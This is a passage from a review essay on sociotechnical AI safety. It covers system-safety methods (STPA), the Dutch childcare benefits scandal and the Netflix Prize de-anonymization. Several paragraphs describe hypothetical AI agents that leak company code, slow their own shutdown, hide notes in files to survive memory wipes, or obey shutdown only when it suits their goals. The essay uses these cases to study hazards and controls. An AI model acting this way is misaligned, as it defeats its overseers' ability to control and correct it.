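These estimates are rough because they assume that OpenAI's figures hold for other companies' chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues give only a 59% probability that exposure was growing while harm per conversation fell, and they assign most of the remaining probability to "unclassifiable". The example still shows that a research agenda should not rank problems by the number of database entries.

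News-based collections also favour sudden, dramatic events over slow and diffuse harm. Researchers who took their problems from incident databases would find many car crashes and deepfakes, but might overlook harms such as screen addiction and the treatment of data workers, which Raji and Dobbe (2020) specifically wanted them to consider.

Incident collections are better suited to testing whether a set of categories has gaps, which does not require a representative sample. Raji and Dobbe did something close to this with their few cases. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) similarly defends incident collections as reasonable material for testing ways of mapping risk.

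Regulation may produce better evidence about causes, but that evidence may not become public. The third draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI committed signatories to give authorities a root cause analysis of serious incidents. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the reports required under the EU's AI Act go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them.

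### Does safety research ignore deployed systems?

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, a systematic review of mainly peer-reviewed research, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh examined what researchers study, which incident records cannot show. They searched two large indexes of academic papers for work on AI or machine learning. The title, abstract or keywords had to contain a form of "safe", "robust" or "align", along with terms for stages in a system's life, such as design and operation. The search closed on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". After reading titles, abstracts and then full texts, they kept 383 papers, about one in seven.

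They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group concerned noisy data and outliers, followed by lack of monitoring and system misspecification, meaning that developers misunderstand what a system needs to do. Unsafe exploration and changing data distributions, both closely related to problems on the 2016 list, had fewer papers. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", included the few papers that directly discussed existential risk.

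Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety research addresses a wide range of practical problems with current systems. This is a good answer to people who think the field is only about human extinction, but it doesn't answer Raji and Dobbe's earlier complaint that researchers can work on practical problems without studying systems in use. For example, a researcher can make an image classifier more robust to noisy labels without ever studying one that a hospital or police force uses.

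The review offers mixed evidence on that complaint. Its largest cluster of related terms combines development and deployment with human health, trust and accountability, so researchers evidently have real use in mind when they explain why their work matters. But most of the studies of safe reinforcement learning ran in simulation, and the reviewers describe real-world tests of robots and other physical systems as relatively limited.

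The review weakens the charge that safety researchers ignore present-day problems, but it leaves open how much they study systems in use, because it excluded application-specific work that offered no broader lessons for AI safety. That rule could easily exclude a study of why one hospital's diagnostic tool failed, which is the kind of work Raji and Dobbe wanted more of. The rule suits a review of general methods, but it partly accounts for a shortage of deployment studies among the 383 papers.

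### The divide between safety and ethics

Much of the research on deployed systems is published as AI ethics rather than AI safety. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,780 AI safety papers with 1,770 AI ethics papers. The ethics papers came from two conferences, including the one that published the 283-case study. The safety papers were the 383 from the earlier review plus 1,397 from research organisations and individual researchers. One author labelled the risks and remedies in each paper from its title and abstract.

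The comparison most clearly supports Raji and Dobbe's theme of wider stakeholders. Ethics researchers often used participatory methods, in which the people affected help shape the work, but such methods were "almost completely absent" from the safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also report that both fields consider it important to ask stakeholders what safety requires, so safety researchers seem to accept the principle more often than they carry it out. An abstract may not mention everyone the researchers consulted, but that would apply to the ethics papers too.

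The fields overlap more on other subjects. Both study unreliable benchmarks, poor explanations of how systems reach decisions, weak governance, malicious use and distributional shift, though often for different reasons. With distributional shift, for example, safety researchers worry that a system will perform worse on unfamiliar data, while ethics researchers ask whether it will become less fair. The titles and abstracts of the two fields' papers have become more similar over time, with safety papers moving towards ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that part of the recent convergence may come from researchers using the same AI writing tools.

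They describe four ways the two camps deal with each other. In "radical confrontation", people try to discredit the other side, such as by accusing the founders of AI safety of bad motives or dismissing ethics research as not technical enough. In "disengagement", people decline to discuss the disagreement. In "compartmentalized coexistence", the camps share conferences and committees but keep separate agendas, and sometimes reinvent each other's ideas without citing them. In "critical bridging", which the authors recommend, people state their disagreements openly and look for problems to work on together. The authors did not count how often each occurs, so we can't tell which is typical.

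The 2020 paper is closest to critical bridging, because Raji and Dobbe took another group's definitions seriously enough to test them. Amodei and colleagues supported research on fairness and policy but left it to others, which looks more like compartmentalised coexistence. This division of labour is sensible when the problems are separate, but it works less well when a technical fault and neglected supervision contribute to the same death, as in the Uber case.

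The 2026 comparison probably makes the two fields look further apart than they are. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted every paper into one field or the other and again left out safety work on specific applications. They also excluded "sociotechnical AI safety" as a separate approach because they found it unclear what the term means in practice and how such work differs from existing safety research.

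## The case for treating safety as a property of the whole system

Since 2020, Dobbe has tried to give "sociotechnical AI safety" a definite meaning by borrowing from system safety, an engineering discipline with decades of experience in fields such as aviation. In his 2022 chapter, Dobbe applies seven lessons from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of that discipline, to AI:

1. High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.
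2. Accidents involve the whole sociotechnical system, so a chain of events leading back to one "root cause" explains them poorly.
3. Probabilities may not be the best way to understand or communicate risk.
4. Operators' errors are a product of the environment they work in.
5. Highly reliable software is not necessarily safe.
6. Systems tend to drift towards higher risk, and managers can detect the drift.
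7. Blame makes it harder to learn from accidents.

Dobbe pairs each lesson with a practice. For the fourth lesson, he recommends designs that give operators time to act and let them notice and undo a mistake before it does harm. For the sixth, he recommends audits, accident investigations and reporting systems, and he warns that staff avoid reporting when they fear someone will use the information against them.

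### Reliable components in unsafe systems

A component is reliable if it consistently meets its specification, while a system is safe if it avoids losses that people consider unacceptable. In his 2025 policy brief, Dobbe uses two examples to distinguish these properties. An accurate facial recognition system can help malicious users persecute a minority, and the better it works, the more it helps them. Weather predictions in aviation are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because new measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes.

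The first example involves deliberate misuse, which Amodei and colleagues could say is not an accident in their sense, but the same thing can happen without malice. Suppose a hospital's model misses 5% of infections, and doctors who know its weaknesses catch 80% of the cases it misses. The hospital then misses 1% of infections ($0.05 \times 0.2$). A new model misses only 2%, but the doctors come to trust it and catch only 10% of the cases it misses. The hospital now misses 1.8% ($0.02 \times 0.9$), so improving the model has made the whole system less safe.

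A robust model keeps performing well on unfamiliar or hostile inputs. Robustness tests might correctly rate the hospital's second model above its first, but they would not detect the change in the doctors' behaviour. Good test results are therefore evidence about one component, and somebody also has to find out what people do with its output. Reliability still matters, though. Pilots can tolerate a bad forecast only because their instruments and training are dependable.

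Dobbe fairly cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as an example of work that concentrates on the technical parts of an AI system, but the 2016 paper does not simply equate reliability with safety. In its example, a robot breaks a vase because it has perfectly learned the wrong objective. According to Leveson, nearly all the serious software accidents of the previous twenty years came from flawed requirements rather than coding errors, and a wrong objective function is much like a flawed requirement. Dobbe and the paper differ more over where to add the missing constraint. "Concrete Problems" explores ways to build it into the objective or the learning process, while Dobbe would also consider the operator's working conditions, the organisation's procedures and the law.

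### The process model

To extend the analysis beyond the AI model, Dobbe uses what system safety engineers call a *process model*. It describes a controller, which may be a program, a person or both together, acting on some process. The controller must meet four conditions:

- *Goal:* it has objectives to meet and safety constraints to enforce.
- *Action:* it can affect the state of the process.
- *Observability:* it can find out what state the process is in, through measurements or other feedback.
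- *Model:* it contains a model of how the process behaves. A human controller also needs a model of how the AI behaves.

An automatic insulin pump is a simple example. Its goal is to keep a patient's blood sugar within a range and never let it fall dangerously low. The pump acts by releasing insulin, observes blood sugar through a glucose sensor, and uses a model of how insulin and food change it.

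Suppose the patient goes for a run after lunch. Exercise lowers blood sugar, but the pump's model leaves exercise out, so the pump gives the usual dose for the meal and the patient's blood sugar falls too low. The sensor, the software and the pump all met their specifications. The patient may also wrongly believe that the pump allows for exercise, in which case she will not think to eat something before the run.

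Leveson argues that accidents often occur when the controller's model of a process does not match the process itself. The controller may then take a harmful action, fail to take a necessary one, act at the wrong time, or stop an action too soon or too late.

Several problems on the 2016 list fit these conditions quite well. Negative side effects concern the goal, scalable oversight concerns observability, and distributional shift concerns the model. The action condition has no close counterpart on the list. It covers cases where someone knows a system is doing harm but lacks the authority, time or means to stop it. The conditions also apply to managers and regulators, who control their processes through budgets and rules.

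### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, step by step

Dobbe's most detailed public-sector example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. He reports that the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud and had used a risk classification system. He cites a 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority into the processing of benefit applicants' nationality, and describes the algorithms as discriminating by ethnicity and income. Many families fell deeply into debt and had to sell their homes or vehicles, and Dobbe also mentions forced divorces and suicides.

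The figure of 26,000 does not measure how much harm the algorithms caused. Officials made the accusations under what Dobbe calls a broader policy and governance structure, and some of the families might have been accused even without a risk model.

Dobbe finds that the system failed all four conditions. It informed decisions about families (action), used illegitimate inputs (observability), did not represent what a false accusation would do to a household (model), and lacked safeguards against false accusations (goal). He argues that a proper process model would have included the effect of errors on families' finances and health.

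Dobbe's account of the case has enough detail to illustrate System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's procedure for finding hazards, although he does not apply it himself. Mylius (2025) describes four stages of STPA in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*.

Analysts first identify *losses*, which are outcomes that stakeholders want to avoid, such as a family losing its home after a false accusation. They then identify *hazards*, which are system states that lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. Here, the hazard might be that the benefits authority treats an entitled family as fraudulent and the family cannot get the decision corrected in time. The analyst assumes that the family has no savings, because a family with large savings might keep its home despite the hazard. Reversing the hazard gives a safety constraint, namely that the authority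 must not collect money from a family that has had no effective chance to contest the accusation.

The next stage is to draw a diagram of the *control structure*. In a simplified version, lawmakers set rules for the benefits authority, its managers instruct caseworkers, and caseworkers make decisions about families with advice from the risk model. Feedback should travel the other way, through objections, court rulings and information about families in debt. A missing arrow can be a finding. For example, managers cannot meet the observability condition if nobody tells them how many accusations turn out to be false.

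Analysts then take each control action and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the action "demand repayment", the list might look like this:

| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Controller does not act | The authority fails to demand repayment from an organised fraud ring, which continues to take money |
| Action itself causes a hazard | The authority demands repayment from an entitled family |
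| Wrong time or order | The authority collects the money before it has heard the family's objection |
| Wrong duration | The authority goes on collecting after a court has cleared the family |

Mylius explains that analysts at this stage do not ask why an unsafe action would occur or whether a safeguard already prevents it. The table's examples are possibilities to investigate, not findings about what Dutch officials did.

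In the last stage, analysts write *loss scenarios* that explain how each unsafe action could happen. A caseworker might demand repayment from a family entitled to the money because the model gave it a high score based on income or ethnicity. She might also mistake a high score for evidence of fraud, or have too little time to read the file. Developers could address the first scenario by removing the discriminatory inputs, but only the authority or lawmakers could guarantee a hearing before collection. Dobbe similarly concludes that the constraints should have included legal protection and due process for families who disputed a decision.

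"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) provides terms for part of this case. Harm to families is a negative side effect of a system whose objective rewards only fraud detection, and a designer could add a penalty for false accusations. But a penalty would only make false accusations rarer, and a family that was still falsely accused would need a way to appeal.

The result also depends heavily on which losses analysts list in the first stage. If analysts at a benefits authority list only the loss of public money, the same procedure will produce better ways to catch fraud and leave out the harm to families. Dobbe recognises this danger, writing that system safety methods "redraw, solidify and impose power relationships" and that vulnerable people should take part in the decisions.

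Dobbe also claims an analysis that included the human side would "naturally" have identified these hazards. That may be true, but looking back at the scandal can't show whether analysts would have thought of the appeals procedure beforehand, or whether ministers would have listened to them.

### Is "safe general-purpose AI" a contradiction?

Dobbe published his 2025 brief about a week after the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI to which 96 experts contributed. He objects mainly to the report's definitions. Its glossary defines a system as one or more AI models combined with components such as an interface or a content filter, which leaves out the people who use it. It defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. Under those definitions, training operators or banning some uses would not count as changing the AI system.

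Dobbe also objects that the survey's discussion of "unintended" harm from malfunctions focuses on what users intend. He argues that once developers know a kind of malfunction is likely, they can foresee the harm and should take responsibility for preventing it. He credits the survey with recommending system safety approaches in its chapter on managing risk, but notes that its executive summary leaves them out.

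Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. He argues that nobody can call software safe without specifying where and how people will use it. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so its developer cannot establish that it is safe in general. He adds that generality makes software more complex and its requirements harder to state, a problem Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". He would therefore prefer simpler models, or no AI, for many safety-critical uses.

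This is a good argument against certifying a model once and treating every product built on it as safe. It does not show that every such product is dangerous. Dobbe asks whether general-purpose AI is fundamentally unsafe and answers only "in some ways, yes". Engineers use general-purpose parts, such as operating systems, in many products and check each product separately. A safeguard inside a model can also be useful because it applies in many settings that the developer does not control. If anyone can download a model and use it at home, there may be no operator or manager to enforce a constraint from outside.

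More than a year later, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) made much the same complaint in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They cite the 2025 survey and an update on technical safeguards from later that year as examples of a technical approach to AI safety. They argue that many such approaches confuse making a system work better with making it safe.

### Six lessons from past disasters

The title *Unsafe at any AUC* adapts Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a 1965 book that criticised carmakers for blaming crashes on drivers and roads. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of a model's performance. Kroll and colleagues argue that disasters which look like freak accidents usually came from known hazards that people did not act on. They draw six "unlearned lessons" from such cases.

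| Lesson | Example from a disaster | How it appears in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | NASA lost sight of the temperatures at which the Challenger shuttle could launch safely | Developers treat benchmark scores as evidence of safety |
| Incentives | Business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem of the 737 MAX | Companies reward releases and growth, and safety reviewers have no veto |
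| Permanent rush cultures | The US Navy cut safety work from the overhaul of the submarine *Scorpion* to return it to service sooner | Companies release products quickly because they believe they are in an "AI race" |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank changed the assumptions in its risk model after a test revealed a weakness | Companies sideline research on harms |
| Safe components do not imply safe systems | Chernobyl's operators insisted that they had followed procedure, and investigators identified no specific failed component | Developers rely on filters and on models that guard other models |
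| Kick the can | Air France 447's pilots took the main blame for a crash that also involved the design of the automation | A "human in the loop" takes the blame for a model's error |

Like Raji and Dobbe, Kroll and colleagues picked their cases, so the examples cannot show how much a rush culture raises the risk. Many organisations are always in a hurry and never have a disaster. The categories also overlap, since Chernobyl illustrates three of the six.

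One of their AI examples would fit easily into Amodei and colleagues' 2016 list as a case of a wrong objective function. A healthcare model used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how ill they were. Black patients in the United States tend to have less spent on them for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Kroll and colleagues ask why developers who were explicitly concerned about bias failed to notice the problem, which is a question about the organisation.

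Kroll and colleagues hold that risk arises when components interact within specific, real systems. Their rejection of risk "from AI" is the most controversial part of the paper. They refuse to treat AI as "a disaster in itself" or to consider risks from hypothetical future inventions, especially when doing so draws attention away from present systems. They associate such concerns with an influential community that, in their view, ignores the lessons of safety science.

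That last claim usefully corrects discussions of what "an AI" might do that never mention who runs it, what it can access or who can turn it off, but it doesn't justify ignoring systems that do not exist yet. Engineers use hazard analysis partly to find dangers before a system is built, and several researchers have used Leveson's methods to study loss of control, one of the main worries about future AI. An organisation that dismissed a warning as hypothetical might also be showing the "no bad news" culture that Kroll and colleagues criticise.

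### Trials on AI systems

The broadest test of STPA on AI is by Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*. They analysed three systems:

- a linear regression model, under development in the Netherlands, that predicts sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) in premature babies
- a Canadian reinforcement learning system that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes
- text-to-image models that artists use to draw storyboards for videos.

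To learn about the sepsis model, the lead author met the developer and a data scientist, but she relied mainly on a published paper. For the insulin system, she met monthly with two researchers for eight months. For the image models, she interviewed eight people and ran a workshop with 15 participants. She then carried out the STPA steps, compared the hazards with published research and expert opinion, and had her co-authors review the analyses. The team drew three control diagrams for each case.

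Rismani and colleagues conclude that the main steps work for AI but need some changes. Traditional analyses concentrate on deaths, damaged property and environmental harm. The team added losses such as privacy, creativity and a patient's comfort and autonomy. They also found that the same component can change roles. The sepsis model only advises doctors, who are free to ignore it, but it becomes a controller in practice if the hospital requires them to follow it. The team also included scenarios in which retraining or wider use changes a model's abilities faster than the safeguards change. *RL-STPA* (2026) similarly argues that analysts of reinforcement learning must reinterpret the steps when a trained neural network, and not an engineered component, makes the control decisions.

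In the sepsis case, an audit of the model alone might find its accuracy and fairness acceptable, yet a baby could still die because a doctor trusted or misread an imperfect alert. Analysts can see this danger only if they examine the model and the doctor together, as the method does. Some of the study's hazards are less distinctive, however. For example, an ordinary test should reveal that a model fails to meet its performance requirements.

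Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to leak the company's code. He took the scenario from work on "AI control", which develops safeguards meant to hold even if the agent tries to defeat them. The unsafe actions he lists include a team being slow to shut the agent down and the agent storing notes in files so they survive a deliberate wipe of its memory. Mylius finds that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss, and recommends using it alongside tests of the model.

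*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) turns STPA into a table of prompts for safety staff. STAMP, the theory behind STPA, describes an accident as a failure to keep a system within its safety constraints. One prompt concerns an AI that obeys a shutdown command only when shutting down does not interfere with its own goals. The paper covers only the simplest arrangement, in which people control a process that contains an AI during normal operation, and leaves out groups of AI agents, self-improving systems, and the managers and regulators above the human controller. The last omission is awkward because supporters of STPA recommend it for including organisations.

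The following year, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) put more emphasis on organisations in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They used STPA and two related methods to examine an imaginary company, reconstructed from AI developers' published documents, that lets AI agents write its internal code. They found that the documents describe access controls and monitoring in some detail but often do not say who is responsible for governance. For example, the documents identify someone who can expand the use of a model but nobody with a matching power to reduce it. The companies may well have such people without disclosing them, so this is evidence only about the public documents.

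These trials are not fully independent. Dobbe helped write the first, Mylius advised Barrett's team, and Sean Fillingham worked on both papers about loss of control.

### Objections and replies

The trials show that analysts can apply STPA to AI systems and identify plausible hazards, but not that companies using the method have fewer accidents. Kroll and colleagues describe the usefulness of STAMP for AI as an open question and acknowledge that, as in all research on reducing risk, the absence of accidents does not prove that a system is safe.

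Because serious accidents are rare, a direct test of STPA would also have to be very large. If one deployment in 1,000 causes a serious accident each year and STPA halves that rate, a trial would need about 47,000 deployments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Proponents therefore point to the method's record in other industries, which is relevant but comes mostly from systems whose abilities do not change after an update.

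Another objection, which Rismani and colleagues acknowledge, is that the analysis takes time and expertise, and companies without an incentive to do it may not bother. They provide templates and a worked example to make it easier. Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If part-time means half-time, that is only about five months of one person's work. However, the pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services, and the estimate was made in hindsight. Mylius also suggests that language models could do part of the analysis, although companies would then have to check the models' output for missed hazards.

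A broader analysis may also lead to more controls, which can make a system harder to understand. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are a normal result of complexity, and he and later researchers have disagreed about whether extra safeguards help. Kroll and colleagues follow Leveson's reply that a control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model. Better still, engineers can redesign the system so that the hazard cannot arise, which reduces both risk and complexity. In the childcare case, this could mean not using the risk model at all.

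STPA also depends on what analysts can imagine. Carlucci and colleagues write that different analysts using the same sources would plausibly find different hazards, but that the method leaves a written record of each judgement, so others can challenge it. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts from different backgrounds work separately and then compare their lists. This should catch individual oversights, but it won't help if the whole group shares a blind spot. Barrett and colleagues accept that no hazard analysis, including STPA, can guarantee a complete list.

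This limitation is more serious when a component searches for ways around its constraints. Unlike a valve, a learning agent may find a gap in the control diagram if the gap leads to a higher reward. STPA can include this kind of behaviour if the analyst thinks of it, as Mylius did in his example of an agent that hides notes in files. An agent that is better than its analysts at finding loopholes could use one they had not listed.

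Barrett and colleagues reply that system safety has always dealt with components of this kind, because its systems include people, who are hard to understand and sometimes deceptive. For example, a chief executive can control an organisation that is much more capable than she is. They concede that AI may differ from people in its speed, in how hard it pursues a goal and in the scale on which it can deceive. The comparison is also limited because an executive relies on employees who report one another, fear the law and need their wages, and an AI agent may have no equivalent motives.

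Even with a complete list of hazards, developers would not necessarily know how to enforce every constraint. STPA might produce the rule that an agent must not send confidential code outside the company. Network restrictions could enforce part of this rule, but getting the agent to respect it in unanticipated situations is the kind of technical problem that Amodei and colleagues wanted researchers to solve. Dobbe acknowledges that building constraints into the training of AI systems is notoriously hard and that nobody has a workable solution at scale. He proposes adding safeguards outside the model, which is sensible as long as the AI cannot defeat those too.

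Barrett and colleagues argue that modelling an AI too capable for any control structure to hold could still be useful, because designers might learn that they should not build it. This fits poorly with their statement elsewhere that the framework does not address whether anyone should train or deploy more capable systems. The argument also assumes that a company would stop if it could not find an effective control. Kroll and colleagues say that before many past disasters, people knew about the hazards and went ahead anyway.

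## The case against taking the designer's intent as the standard

If a company knows its product will harm people and releases it anyway, the harm is not an accident as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) defines the term, because the designer expected it. Raji and Dobbe object that this definition leaves out harm that designers foresee and accept because it falls on somebody else.

### Accepted harms and harms of production

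Raji and Dobbe raise the objection in their discussion of negative side effects. They write that researchers often describe such effects as unanticipated, but that the reward that benefits a system's owner is sometimes "inherently harmful to another population". One of their examples is screen addiction, especially among young people, which they thought had not yet much influenced companies' decisions. Suppose a video service trains its recommender to maximise viewing time, and its own surveys show that some teenagers are losing sleep, as the company expected. The recommender is doing what its designers wanted.

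The 2016 paper's list of problems covers this case better than its definition of an accident does. An effect can count as a side effect even if the designer knows that the objective ignores it, so a researcher could treat the lost sleep as one and write a penalty for it. But the penalty only helps if the company uses it, and a company that earns money from viewing time has a reason not to.

Raji and Dobbe also describe "harms of production", which people suffer before a model has made any decision. Developers of facial recognition collect millions of faces to train and test their models, although international standards treat faces as sensitive biometric information. Companies pay annotators badly to label large amounts of data, some of it graphic. Storing data and training models uses energy, and the resulting climate damage disproportionately harms people with low incomes. Raji and Dobbe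 rely on other researchers for these claims and give no figures, so they show that these harms exist but not how large they are.

The harms of collecting and labeling training data are usually foreseeable, since a company that commissions labels knows how much it pays for them. Testing the finished model would not reveal these harms, because the same model could result whether its annotators were paid well or badly. Technical research can still reduce some of them, for example by developing methods that learn from fewer faces and so invade fewer people's privacy.

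### The Netflix Prize in numbers

Raji and Dobbe use the Netflix Prize as an example of a conflict between a company and the people in its data. On 2 October 2006, Netflix, then an online DVD rental service, offered $1 million for a better way to predict which films its subscribers would like. It published 100,480,507 ratings by 480,189 subscribers, about an eighth of its customers at the end of 2005. It replaced their names with numbers but included the date of each rating. Netflix told customers on its website that they probably couldn't reliably identify even their own ratings, because the data were only a small sample and it had altered some of them.

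Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that this assurance was wrong. Their attack starts from a few facts about a person, such as some films she has mentioned to a colleague. A program compares these facts with every published record and gives each record a score, in which film $i$ has the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{\log n_i}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of subscribers who rated the film. Obscure films therefore count for more. A match on a film that 100 subscribers rated has 2.5 times the weight of a match on one that 100,000 rated. The program then compares the best score with the second best, and reports a match only if the gap is more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. This guards against naming the wrong person when the right record is not in the sample.

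| What the attacker knows | Subscribers identified |
|---|---|
| Two ratings, with dates correct to within 3 days | 68% |
| Eight ratings, of which two may be wrong, with dates correct to within 14 days | 99% |
| Eight ratings of films outside the 500 most rated, of which two may be wrong, with no dates | 84% |

Picking one record out of 480,189 takes about 19 bits of information, or the answers to 19 yes-or-no questions. When two dated ratings did not single out a subscriber, they left about eight candidates, so only about 3 more bits were needed.

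Narayanan and Shmatikov drew the attacker's knowledge from the data set itself, so the percentages measure how distinctive the records are, not how many subscribers a stranger could name. For a more realistic test, they took the public ratings of a few dozen Internet Movie Database users, looked for the same people in the Netflix data, and found two matches. The best candidate was 28 standard deviations ahead of the next for one user and 15 ahead for the other, while the gap for nearly everyone else was at most 2. They could not confirm either match independently, but gaps that large are very unlikely to be due to chance. One matched user's private ratings included films that suggested his politics and religious views.

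Netflix's alterations gave little protection. Narayanan and Shmatikov obtained the real rating histories of two acquaintances whose records were in the data and found that Netflix had altered at most 1 of 306 ratings for one and 5 of 229 for the other.

### The cancelled second contest

When Netflix announced a second contest on 6 August 2009, research on de-anonymizing the data from the first had been public for nearly three years. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2010) wrote in an open letter to Netflix that their first draft came out two weeks after the data. However, Mithal's (2010) letter closing a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into the second contest places the research after the end of the first.

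The new data would have included subscribers' ages, genders and postcodes. Paul Ohm, a law professor, called the plan irresponsible in a Princeton CITP blog post, *Netflix's Impending (But Still Avoidable) Multi-Million Dollar Privacy Blunder*. He cited a well-known estimate that gender, postcode and date of birth uniquely identify 87% of Americans. Netflix planned to give ages instead of dates of birth, but Ohm calculated that age, gender and postcode would still narrow many subscribers' identities to a few hundred people at most, even before anyone looked at their films.

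The Commission's staff contacted Netflix in October 2009. On 17 December, subscribers sued over what their complaint called "the largest voluntary privacy breach to date", according to a summary by the law firm Proskauer, *Netflix sued for largest voluntary privacy breach to date* (2009). One of them, a lesbian mother suing as "Jane Doe", said the release had outed her. The suit sought more than $2,500 for each of over two million customers (The Advocate, 2009), which comes to more than $5 billion. The subscribers' claims included breach of the Video Privacy Protection Act and public disclosure of private facts, according to Courthouse News.

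Netflix cancelled the contest on 12 March 2010. Its chief product officer mentioned the inquiry and the lawsuit in his announcement, which TheWrap's *Whoops! Netflix Gets Caught by FTC, Cancels Contest* quotes. Netflix also told the Commission that it would give any future data only to researchers who accepted contractual limits on its use. Mithal closed the inquiry without deciding whether Netflix had broken the law.

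Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have been as willing to compromise without legal pressure. Years of published research did not stop the second contest, but a regulator and a lawsuit ended it within about five months, which supports their view. It is unclear whether the regulator or the lawsuit mattered more, or whether bad publicity would eventually have had the same effect.

### A limit or a refutation?

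The case is a weaker example of a knowingly accepted harm than Raji and Dobbe suggest. In 2006, Netflix publicly maintained that the data were safe. Ohm, who strongly criticized the second contest, found no fault with the first. He wrote that Netflix had consulted computer scientists, and that the ease of the attack seemed to surprise other experts too. The complaint says Netflix "knowingly" disclosed the ratings, but Netflix could have known it was publishing ratings without knowing that strangers could identify the people who gave them.

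The second contest is better evidence that Netflix was willing to accept a known risk, but it never took place, and Netflix may not have believed the warnings about it. A reader of Ohm's post quoted what he said was Netflix's reply to a customer, which promised that no engineer could link anyone's name to the data. The case therefore consists of a harm Netflix apparently did not expect and a plan it abandoned.

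It is also unclear which system failed. Netflix's managers, not a recommendation algorithm, exposed people by publishing the data, so the case fits the 2016 definition only if "the system" includes the contest.

A case can show that a definition is unsuitable for some purpose, though it cannot prove the definition false. If the purpose is to choose technical problems for research, the Netflix case is no objection to the intent standard. If the purpose is to judge whether a company acted safely, the standard has a perverse result, because the more a company learns about a danger, the fewer of the resulting harms can count as accidents. If a stranger had identified a subscriber in early October 2006, the harm would have been unexpected and so an accident, but the same identification would no longer have counted as one after Netflix had read and believed the research.

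The complaint against Netflix alleged that the company "knew or should have known" that the data were not properly protected, according to Bloomberg Law's *Consumers Allege Netflix Failed to Protect ‘Anonymized’ Data, Violated Privacy Policies* (2010). Under that standard, a company gains nothing by ignoring research or by accepting a harm it has foreseen. But somebody still has to decide which foreseeable harms are acceptable, because almost every useful product has some.

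### Abstraction traps

Netflix took "anonymous" to mean "without names", and nothing in the mathematics of the contest gave anyone a reason to question this. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) analyses such mistakes using five "abstraction traps" from a 2019 paper on fairness by Selbst and four colleagues. Abstraction here means choosing which part of the world a technical model will represent.

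| Trap | The mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out part of the system that matters | Researchers make a risk score fair without considering the wider system in which officials use it |
| Portability | Reusing a solution where it does not fit | Researchers treat loan decisions and detention before trial as the same problem |
| Formalism | Taking a mathematical measure for the whole of a human idea | A model satisfies a fairness formula, but people judge fairness by the procedure |
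| Ripple effect | Overlooking how a technology changes the society around it | Researchers model how self-driving cars will affect traffic but do not ask whether such cars should become the main form of transport |
| Solutionism | Believing that technology alone can solve a political problem | Engineers try to build compliant systems while EU privacy law leaves "consent" vague, and powerful companies fill the gap with their own standards |

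The Netflix Prize illustrates at least two of these. The contest ranked entries by the accuracy of their predictions, so its frame left out the subscribers' exposure. Removing names was also a formal substitute for what subscribers meant by anonymity.

Every model leaves something out, so after any failure a critic can say that the developers fell into the framing trap. Andrus and colleagues accept that technical work will always need abstractions. They recommend considering the traps in reverse order, starting with whether a technical solution is worth designing at all. The checklist is sensible, but a developer can't tell from it which omissions will matter.

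Andrus and colleagues also explain why different researchers leave out different things. They compare three fields, each of which came to social questions through a particular fear:

- *AI safety* grew out of concern that very capable systems might escape their designers' control, with human *extinction* as the worst result. Its researchers forecast what AI will be able to do and study value alignment, which means matching a system's objective to what people want. They borrow much of their mathematics from economics.
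- *Fair machine learning* began among data-mining researchers who noticed bias in their systems. Journalists' investigations and arguments from anti-discrimination law then drew attention to *inequality*. Its researchers write mathematical criteria for fairness, some of which no system can satisfy at the same time, and they engage most readily with social scientists.
- *Human-in-the-loop autonomy* is the authors' own name for work on robots and automated infrastructure that interact with people. It inherited a concern with physical *accidents* from robotics and aerospace. For example, a self-driving car might plan a lane change around what other drivers will probably do, with a mathematically verified safe manoeuvre in reserve in case they do something else.

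The 2016 paper doesn't fit this scheme neatly. It calls its subject AI safety, but its examples of robots and vases are closer to the third field, and some of the concerns it raises about autonomy are closer to the first. The comparison still shows that "accident" is one community's idea of what can go wrong. A fairness researcher looking at the same system might have started with the people it classifies.

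### "Hard Choices" and the limits of formalism

Suppose that developers draw the box widely enough to include everyone. They may still disagree about what would count as safe. Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, argue that mathematics alone cannot settle this kind of disagreement. (Gilbert also co-wrote the paper by Andrus and colleagues, so the two are not independent.)

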